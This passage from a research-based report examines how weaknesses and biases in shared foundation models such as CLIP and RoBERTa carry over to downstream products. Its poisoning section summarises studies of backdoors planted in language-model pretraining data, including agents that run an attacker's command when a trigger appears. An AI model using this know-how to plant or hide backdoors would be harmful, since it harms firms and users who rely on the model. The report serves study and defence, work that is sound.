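That doesn't prove that the models fail independently, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them looked like noise, but it became apparent as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

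The cause of shared failures determines what would help. If two products fail together because they use the same model, switching one of them to a different model may solve the problem. If the cause is a gap in the data that every developer uses, a new supplier will help only if it has different data. In the earlier speech recognition example, speakers of African American English might look "hard" for every model only because every developer had too few recordings of them.

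Errors in the answer key can also make two models appear to have made the same mistake when both are right. This affects accurate models most. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, they can explain at most one in eight of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to half of those of a model that scores 90%. Part of the link between accuracy and agreement on the leaderboards could therefore come from bad answer keys.

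Labelling errors are more common in some tests than in others. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, a similar collection, the figure was 10%, about the same as for ImageNet as a whole.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a comparison of three models on a test of 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, all the usable answers agreed with one another and contradicted the answer key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Some of the unanimous answers may therefore be shared mistakes rather than signs of an error in the key.

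*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) examined several of these explanations together. Fifteen open-weight models estimated 529 quantities. With the influence of extreme cases limited, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was about 0.65. The study found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models. These results count against faulty reference answers or a shared base model as the main cause. More likely causes are the questions themselves and knowledge the models learned from similar text, but the study could not separate the two.

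The way models write may help predict which ones fail together, even if their company and model family are poor guides. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well two models' responses compressed together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when combined. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that models with less similar patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation between pairs that remained after those adjustments.

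### Why several suppliers may give less protection than expected

A firm might buy models from several suppliers so that one model's mistakes are outvoted by the others. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If every pair of n equally accurate models has a correlation of r, the n models together are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes five models that classified software with a correlation of about 0.52, which made them worth about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, and adding models beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

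Adding models that are worse than the best one can also reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not know which one to believe. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found no combination that beat their best single model.

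Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. If a firm replaces one with an equally accurate model from another family and r falls to 0.26, the share accepted by both drops to 8.2%. If the new model instead accepts 25% of false claims, with r still at 0.26, that share is 9.5%, and most of the reduction is lost.

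Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect in practice. They used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Careful selection can reduce errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou used their compression measure to choose varied groups of five models. Using majority votes, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

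A second model may be more useful for finding errors than for outvoting them. In the example where two models each accept 20% of false claims and r is 0.26, the second model rejects 59% of the false claims that the first accepts. A firm that sends every disagreement to a person could catch those errors, but it would also have to pay for checking the cases where the second model was wrong. The other 41% would go unnoticed, compared with 20% if the models' errors were independent.

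These studies concern mistakes on particular inputs, so a second supplier may still protect a firm well against an outage or a bad update at the first, provided that the two don't rely on the same underlying model. The supplier's name is a poor guide to whether two models will make mistakes on the same inputs. A firm can learn more by testing both models on a few hundred cases from its own work, with answers it has checked, and counting how often both get the same case wrong.

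## Experiments on inherited security and robustness flaws

Comparing the answers of existing models can show that they fail on the same inputs, but rarely why. Experiments can reveal more about the cause because the researchers know which model each version comes from. They can find or plant a weakness in a shared model, adapt the model in several ways, and check which versions still have the weakness.

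A weakness in CLIP's image encoder can be expected to survive in systems that reuse it. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers representing its content. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two systems that describe pictures and answer questions about them, both pass these numbers to a language model. Their developers trained other parts of the systems but left the encoder unchanged. If a slightly altered photograph of a street produces the numbers for something else, both language models receive the wrong numbers and have no other access to the photograph.

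Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder. But it starts from the shared weights, and brief further training may leave much of what they represent in place.

### The Oxford study of CLIP

An attack transfers when it is made on one model and also works on another. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks made on CLIP transfer to more than 20 systems built by other groups. They altered pictures using only public versions of CLIP, with no access to the systems they were testing, and changed no colour value by more than about 3% of its range.

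The table shows how much of their normal score the systems kept, on average, when tested on altered pictures. The researchers made two sets of these pictures, and each row uses the set that lowered scores more on that task.

| Task | Systems | Share of normal score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel of a picture | 11 | 25% |
| Finding objects of kinds the system had trained on | 6 | 29% |
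| Finding objects of other kinds | The same 6 | 14% |
| Writing captions | 3 | 50% |
| Answering questions about a picture | 2 | 67% |

The losses were largest where the systems relied most on CLIP. A system that looks for a kind of object missing from its own training relies almost entirely on what CLIP learned, and it lost 86% of its score on that task. A system that answers questions can often guess the answer from the wording of the question, so misleading its encoder does less harm.

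The attacks transferred between network designs. Some versions of CLIP are transformers and others are convolutional networks, an older design for images. Pictures made with a transformer version cut the score of one pixel-labelling system built on a convolutional version from 57.0 to 24.8, while pictures made with the matching version cut it to 0.9. For two other systems, pictures made with the mismatched version did slightly more damage than those made with the matching one. The captioning and question-answering systems used neither of the versions the researchers used to make their pictures.

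The versions of CLIP share a training method, which matches pictures with text. The altered pictures transferred much less well when the researchers used encoders of the same design trained only to sort pictures into categories. This suggests that the systems inherited the weakness more from CLIP's training than from its design. However, the study had no comparison group of systems built on unrelated models, so it does not show how much less the same pictures would have damaged them. The percentages also describe research systems that are now several years old, not current products.

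### Full fine-tuning and lighter methods

Most of those systems kept CLIP largely intact. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tested whether changing more of the weights gives more protection. They adapted three image models with different kinds of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) to each of ten sets of pictures. For each set, they separately tried full fine-tuning and two lighter methods that train only small added parts. They then altered test pictures using only the original models.

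The table's first three rows average the results over all three models and all ten sets. The last three show the case where full fine-tuning helped most, a model called DINO adapted to read house numbers in photographs. The figures are the share of altered pictures that the adapted model got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | First lighter method | Second lighter method |
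|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest, average | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Second strongest, average | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Weakest, average | 51% | 63% | 67% |
| Strongest, DINO on house numbers | 37% | 78% | 90% |
| Second strongest, DINO on house numbers | 14% | 63% | 85% |
| Weakest, DINO on house numbers | 5% | 87% | 85% |

Full fine-tuning can therefore stop an attack from transferring, but in this study it seldom stopped the strongest one. It did not do so reliably even for house numbers, so a firm could not have known in advance which result it would get. When the researchers adapted another of the three models to the same house-number photographs, the strongest attack caused more errors after full fine-tuning (90%) than after the lighter methods (82% and 77%).

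*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that pictures altered to fool models built on a shared encoder still worked well after the encoder was fully fine-tuned on four image datasets. The attack also survived pruning, which removes some of a model's weights.

Later work extended the question to language models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that weaknesses carry over to a fine-tuned language model more readily from its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, than from other models.

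An adapted model can also have weaknesses that its parent lacked. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning usually made language models easier to fool, especially the smaller ones. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to recognise hate speech, its accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but the success rate of attacks rose by 20.4%. Attacks became more successful in every training run of RoBERTa, but in only 42% of the runs of Phi-2, a newer and larger model. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on specialised data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A firm that relies on its supplier's security tests would miss such flaws, and correcting the parent model would not remove them.

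### Flaws planted in the training data

The weaknesses described so far were unintentional. An attacker can also try to plant one by getting harmful documents into the text a developer collects for pretraining, which is known as data poisoning. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to make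 them produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

In their tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were never enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the required percentage had been fixed, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

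Poisoning that aims to lower a model's general quality follows a different rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was approximately

C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupt share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which shifted as training went on. More clean data therefore dilutes general damage, but in the 2025 tests it did not dilute a backdoor.

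Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic said in its summary of the study that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

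### Whether planted flaws survive later training

Two studies from 2026 tested whether planted flaws survive later training, and they found opposite effects of model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained the models on clean examples of following instructions. At the highest dose, the poison raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after the clean training. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

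Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action instead. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train each model as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When test requests contained the trigger, the agents ran a command chosen by the attacker in 13% of cases for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. With a different type of trigger, the rates were only 2%, 4% and 10.5%.

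In these figures, a request counts as a success for the attacker if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the 93% is consistent with a chance as low as 8% on any single attempt. That may be enough for an attacker targeting a widely used product, but it is not comparable with Graf and colleagues' measure of an average preference. The difference in what the researchers planted may also matter, because training a model to follow instructions may do more to even out an opinion about two companies than to remove a specific response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

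The results from Souly and colleagues and from Hu, Hu and colleagues do not together prove that 250 documents could compromise a finished product. In the 2026 experiments, 0.1% of the text was far more than 250 documents. When the researchers reduced the number to 2,500 documents, still using the less effective type of trigger, the largest agent ran the command for 1.4% of requests in a single training run.

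Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a flaw. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one scored 58.3%. The poisoned agents almost never ran the command without the trigger. A firm that adapts a poisoned model could run all its usual checks without finding the backdoor, then sell the model to its customers with the backdoor still in it.

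Developers filter out much of the text they collect before training, which also removes some poison. In a simulation by Graf and colleagues, standard filters removed all but 5.5% of the pages that contained planted text, although they were designed to remove poor-quality writing rather than attacks. But if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, even a filter that catches most of them may not protect it. Hu, Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A downstream firm can do that without retraining the model or knowing the trigger, but the flaw remains in the weights.

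### Reliability on unusual inputs

Sharing a model also spreads its strengths, including reliability on unusual inputs. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, far more than most firms that use it could collect. In tests reported in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), it correctly classified 87.9% of a collection of drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, and 59.6% of a collection of sketches, without training for either task. This fits the 2021 comparison in which CLIP far outperformed an older model on sketches.

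Those results support the case for pretraining on broad data, but they do not isolate its effect, because CLIP and the older model also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without pretraining, adapt both to the same task and compare them on unusual inputs.

CLIP's reliability on drawings and sketches does not protect it against deliberate attacks. When Schlarmann and colleagues altered these images by less than 1% of the colour range, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 0.0% on the drawings and from 59.6% to 0.1% on the sketches. A product built on CLIP may therefore recognise a child's drawing of a dog but misidentify a photograph that an attacker has slightly altered.

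### Hardening the shared encoder

If many systems inherit a weakness from one encoder, replacing the encoder should repair them all. Schlarmann and colleagues tried this with CLIP. They trained a new version of the encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same numbers as the original encoder gives the unaltered one. For each training picture x, the training reduces

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and the maximum is over every version z of the picture within a set limit of alteration. The formula also covers the unaltered picture, so the new encoder's output for ordinary pictures stays close to what LLaVA and OpenFlamingo expect. The researchers could put it into both systems without retraining anything else. The hardening took about 0.2% of the computing that went into training CLIP.

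In one test, the researchers altered pictures to make LLaVA produce an exact text, such as false financial advice. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, but none did with an encoder hardened against alterations of up to 4 steps on the 255-step colour scale. A version hardened against only 2 steps also stopped every attack of that size, but 3 of the 150 larger attacks succeeded.

Hardening also stopped pictures altered to mislead one model from misleading another. Pictures made to mislead OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, even though the two systems use different language models. With the lightly hardened encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures. This test was fairly easy, because the pictures had been made for the original encoder. When the researchers attacked the strongly hardened LLaVA directly with the larger alterations, its average score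 over four tasks fell from 65.0 to 26.3, whereas with the original encoder it fell to 1.0.

The protection came at a cost in ordinary accuracy, as the table shows. The first three rows are averages over 13 collections of pictures.

| Test | Original CLIP | Lightly hardened | Strongly hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 73.1% | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| Alterations of up to 2 steps | 0.0% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
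| Alterations of up to 4 steps | 0.0% | 20.5% | 32.4% |
| Drawings and other renditions, unaltered | 87.9% | 85.5% | 80.2% |
| Sketches, unaltered | 59.6% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Satellite images, unaltered | 62.6% | 25.4% | 18.3% |
| LLaVA, average score on four tasks | 76.2 | 71.1 | 65.0 |

The effect on accuracy varied greatly between uses. Light hardening left accuracy on sketches unchanged, so CLIP kept much of its reliability on unusual pictures. But the same hardening cut accuracy on satellite images by more than half. One upstream repair may therefore not suit every product that needs it. A firm that captions photographs might install the new encoder, while a firm that classifies land from satellite images would probably refuse it, particularly if outsiders cannot tamper with its pictures.

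How much accuracy the encoder loses also depends on how a developer hardens it. An earlier method, which trained CLIP to label altered pictures correctly, raised its accuracy on the photographs used for that training but cut its average on the 13 other collections to 60.0% at the lighter setting, 7 points below the newer method. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes another method, which guides the training with better text, and still describes CLIP as the most widely used model of its kind.

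Hardening can also survive fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues adapted an image model that its developers had hardened during pretraining. Their attacks caused errors on fewer than 30% of pictures after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after a lighter method. The strongest attack caused errors on more than 90% of pictures with the unhardened models, although those also had a different design. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, however, hardening the shared encoder only slightly weakened one form of attack and had no effect on another. The weakened attack worked again once the researchers made it stronger.

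A firm does not have to wait for its supplier to fix an inherited flaw. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that downstream developers have no control over pretraining but can harden the model during their own fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues did this for a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories. After hardening against the weakest of their three attacks, the model got 98% of ordinary pictures right but only 26% of those altered by the strongest attack. Hardening against the strongest attack instead raised accuracy on those altered pictures to 88% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 90.5%. A firm that repairs its own copy this way has to accept some loss of accuracy and choose the right attack to prepare for.

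## Experiments on inherited demographic bias

Demographic bias is harder to trace from a shared model to a product built on it than a weakness to altered pictures is. A researcher can try the same altered picture on both. But the model and the product usually do different jobs, so researchers need a separate bias test for each, and the two tests may give conflicting results.

### Bias in the model and bias in the task

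Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, measured bias in language models with questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men", rescaled so that the two add up to 1:

gap = |p(stereotyped answer) − p(opposite answer)|

A model that gives "women" a probability of 0.7 and "men" 0.3 has a gap of 0.4, which researchers call intrinsic bias. Extrinsic bias appears in the finished task, for example when a lender's product wrongly rejects more women than men.

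A large gap does not necessarily lead to biased lending, because after fine-tuning the lender's product may rely on income and past payments without using the model's associations with women. A model with no gap may still learn from the lender's old decisions to reject women.

The bias measured in a shared model also depends on the test data. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared 29 versions of CLIP on captioned photographs of people. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias across the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures containing guitars. A firm that chose a model for a music app by its overall score could therefore have picked the most biased one for that use.

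### Correcting the shared model first

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether correcting a bias in RoBERTa also reduces it in models fine-tuned from the corrected version. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset while correcting a bias, then fine-tuned all its weights on a second dataset without further correction.

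One of the biases they studied affects hate-speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". To correct it, they measured how much the model's prediction for a sentence x changed when they removed a word w that names a group. Calling this change φ(w, x), they trained the model to reduce

ordinary error + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where the sum covers all such words in the sentence and α sets the strength of the correction. The model then has to judge the sentence mainly by its other words.

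The table shows the results on 77,000 test sentences. The score adds up how far the false-alarm rate for each group's name differs from the overall rate, so lower is better. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Treatment of the model | First and second datasets both from Gab | First Stormfront, then Gab | First Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
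| Fine-tuned on the second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Trained on both, no correction | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Trained on both, corrected on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the second only, corrected there | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The upstream correction clearly carried over when both datasets came from Gab. When they came from different sites, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the correction itself lowered the score only from 14.0 to 12.2 in one case and from 8.3 to 6.9 in the other. These drops are small compared with the variation between training runs. Correcting the final task directly worked much better in all three cases.

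The results were mixed for two other biases. With upstream correction, a toxicity detector accepted 81.2% of harmless posts in African American English, up from 78.8%, while direct correction lowered the share slightly. In a task that links pronouns to occupations, the extra training increased the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 8.0 points in the original RoBERTa to 10.5. The correction reduced it only to 9.3, so the original model would still have been the better choice on this measure.

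Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, were more sceptical. They also used RoBERTa. They applied a standard method to remove gendered associations from its representations of words, then fine-tuned it to recognise people's occupations from a collection of more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she", about the same ratio as without the correction.

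They then skipped pretraining and started from random weights. The pattern of bias across occupations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions, so most of this bias must have come from the biographies. A statistical analysis supported this conclusion. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in how often the classifier recognised women relative to men. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one the correction produced for nurses went with a change of only 0.5%.

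Steed and colleagues found that balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation did little to reduce the bias either, perhaps because the wording of the biographies still differed. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups, but this reduced bias only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model classed the single word "gay" as toxic, an association it had probably learned from the web. When the fine-tuning data doesn't mention a group, the shared model's existing associations can still affect its results.

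The two studies corrected different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Jin and colleagues trained the model to stop making a specific error, on a task close to the final one. Steed and colleagues removed general associations between words, hoping this would help on a distant task. An upstream correction seems more likely to survive if it targets the mistake the product would otherwise make.

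### Balanced data and frozen layers

Experiments with images reached a similar disagreement from the other direction, by asking whether good fine-tuning data can remove a bias that the shared model already has. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a simple model that shows how a bias could persist. When a linear classifier with weights w learns from an example x with label y (0 or 1), the weights change by

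−η[σ(w·x) − y]x

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability of label 1 and η is the size of the step. Every change is a multiple of x. If no fine-tuning example contains a certain feature, the weights attached to that feature stay as they were.

To test this in real networks, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a model on them and adapted it to other tasks. Adding the square to a new picture could then make the adapted model misclassify it. They also tried scattering yellow squares at random through the pictures used to adapt the model, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained every layer during adaptation, but not when they trained only the last one.

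To test a demographic bias, they also trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 pictures of celebrities in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The fine-tuned model still relied more on gender to judge age than a model pretrained on balanced data did.

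Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that such biases were often easy to remove. They trained one model to classify faces by gender and three others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 pictures to recognise each of 11 attributes. Starting from the gender model increased bias for only four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. The effect was greater for attributes that were closely linked to gender in the fine-tuning data or harder to see than gender. It shrank with more fine-tuning data and disappeared at about 512 pictures for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

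Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a model built on MoCo, a publicly available image model, wrongly labelled men as having eye bags far more often than women. The table shows the results of Wang and Russakovsky changing the share of women in the training pictures while keeping the test pictures the same. An accuracy score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

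| Women among training faces with eye bags | Accuracy score | Extra false alarms for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

A firm that cannot collect new pictures can give more weight to the ones it has, but this worked less well. Reweighting to 40% left a gap of 17 points.

The same approach helped when the shared model's training data underrepresented some people. ImageNet's photographs come mostly from richer countries. After fine-tuning on 128 pictures, 10% of them from a more geographically varied collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the household objects in that collection. A model pretrained on more varied photographs recognised 13.1% after the same fine-tuning. Doubling the varied share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%. All these scores are low, but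 adding those few pictures improved accuracy more than switching to the model with more varied pretraining.

Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer, and they suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the latter froze some layers. The yellow square experiment is consistent with this explanation. If the frozen layers turn a yellow square into a strong signal, a firm that trains only the last layer can change how much the signal affects the output but cannot stop the frozen layers from producing it.

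Freezing does not explain the result for faces, though, because that bias also survived when Salman and colleagues trained the whole network. A shortage of data does not explain it either, since they used 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags. The similarity of the tasks may matter more. Salman and colleagues' model had learned to judge age, partly from gender, and then had to judge age again, so much of what it had learned was still useful, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's gender model had to learn something new.

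Jin and colleagues found that freezing the shared model preserved a bias correction in only one of three cases. If freezing preserved whatever was in the model, it should have preserved corrections as well as biases. After training on Stormfront and then Gab, the frozen model accepted 84.5% of harmless news sentences that mentioned a group, against 75.3% for the fully fine-tuned one. In the opposite order, the frozen model accepted 64.6% and the fine-tuned one 81.2%. Freezing also made the toxicity detector reject many more harmless posts in African American English. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less flexible, so the small part that can still learn relies on crude cues.

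### Models adapted by prompting

Prompting is now one of the most common ways to adapt a language model, and it changes no weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested whether biases survive prompting in four open-weight models that are now old: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

The main task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Half the sentences had a clear answer and half were ambiguous. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it for male pronouns than for female ones. They did this first with the bare sentence, using the model's probabilities for the next words, and then with a multiple-choice prompt, which sometimes included worked examples. Using the same measure in both settings avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which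 had often compared two unrelated scores.

Across occupations, each model's biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. If a model associated an occupation with men before prompting, it nearly always did so afterwards. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering made no difference; the correlation was at least 0.97.

The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B a question-answering test covering other attributes. The lowest correlation for each attribute was 0.99 for socioeconomic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The age figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only two groups, old and not old, over five runs each. Two points always lie on a straight line, so two tight clusters will give a correlation close to 1 or −1 whenever the groups differ.

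### What a correlation leaves out

None of these correlations measures the size of a bias. Suppose a model's biases for four occupations are +40, +20, −10 and −30 points, where positive values lean towards men. If prompting cuts each bias to a tenth of its size, the correlation between the old and new values is exactly 1. If the biases instead become +8, +6, +4 and +2, the correlation is still above 0.99, although all four have shrunk and two have changed direction.

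That calculation, like Apple's study, uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A rank correlation uses only their order, and would be 1 in both cases because the occupations stay in the same order from most male to most female. Either measure can show that a pattern has survived, but a firm also needs to know the size of the bias in its product.

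Prompting cut the average bias in Llama 3 70B by more than half, from 22.0% to 9.9%, but reduced it only slightly in Falcon 40B, from 29.5% to 28.2%. The correlation stayed at 0.94 in Llama 3 70B and was 0.97 in Falcon 40B, so it does not reflect how much bias prompting removed.

Bias also depended on whether the sentence had a clear answer. In Llama 3 8B, prompting reduced bias from 27.7% to 7.3% on sentences with a clear answer, but bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, on ambiguous ones. A product that asks a model to guess without enough evidence may therefore show far more of the model's bias than one that asks only questions with definite answers.

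### Prompts that try to correct the bias

A firm that rents a hosted model may be able to correct it only through the prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several corrective prompts, and the table shows four of them. Each cell gives the average bias, followed by the correlation with the model's bias before any prompting.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8%; 0.98 | 9.9%; 0.94 | 28.2%; 0.97 |
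| Instruction to be fair | 25.8%; 0.96 | 11.8%; 0.94 | 29.7%; 0.98 |
| Request to answer again without stereotypes | 29.6%; 0.97 | 10.6%; 0.95 | 29.6%; 0.97 |
| Question asked first with neutral placeholders, then with the real terms | 5.7%; 0.69 | 6.0%; 0.88 | 18.0%; 0.93 |
| Statement that all stereotypes are reversed | 18.1%; −0.62 | 29.0%; −0.80 | 15.5%; 0.87 |

Simple appeals to fairness did little to reduce the bias, and slightly worsened it in the second and third models. Neutral placeholders reduced the bias in all three models, but also cut Falcon's accuracy on clear sentences from 93% to 77%. On the question-answering test, the placeholders left Llama 3 8B's correlations for age and socioeconomic status almost unchanged.

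The last row shows that correlation can be a misleading measure of success. The prompts in that row told the model, for example, that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In Llama 3 70B, they turned a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one, but the average bias almost tripled because the model now favoured the opposite stereotypes.

Worked examples were somewhat more reliable. The best result for Llama 3 8B came from 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes and concentrated on the occupations with the worst bias, which brought the average down to 15.1%. A firm has to measure the model's bias for each occupation before it can write such a prompt.

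Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that fairer pretraining is the most direct remedy. Their evidence supports this conclusion for firms that can only write prompts, though they do not claim that the bias before prompting causes the bias after it. Some prompts reduced the bias by more than half, so the evidence does not show that downstream correction fails. A firm would have to test each prompt on its own model and task.

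### Choosing a less biased model

Ramos and colleagues tested whether a less biased shared model leads to a less biased product. They took ten versions of CLIP that were about equally accurate but differed in bias, connected each one to the same language model, and trained the connection on the same data. They then measured bias by gender and skin tone when the finished systems answered questions about pictures or wrote captions.

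The study made 28 comparisons between a measure of bias in CLIP and a measure of bias in the finished systems. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. But it does rule out, for these systems, a link strong and consistent enough for a buyer to rely on.

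This does not contradict Apple's result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Apple compared occupations within one model and found that its pattern of stereotypes persisted, while Ramos and colleagues compared whole models and found that their order from least to most biased did not. If all ten versions of CLIP had exactly the same bias, all ten finished systems could inherit it in full, and comparing those systems would not reveal it.

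Ramos and colleagues suggest that the systems' biases converged because every version of CLIP had to fit the same language model. They measured how similarly the different versions represented a set of pictures. Connecting the versions to the language model raised their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the small remaining differences could still matter for some groups.

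Their experiment is also evidence against the idea that frozen layers generally explain inherited bias. They froze both CLIP and the language model and trained only the small connection between them, yet differences in CLIP's bias did not reliably carry over. A component placed after a frozen model can change how that model's output is represented, and the language model has its own biases.

### Newer evidence

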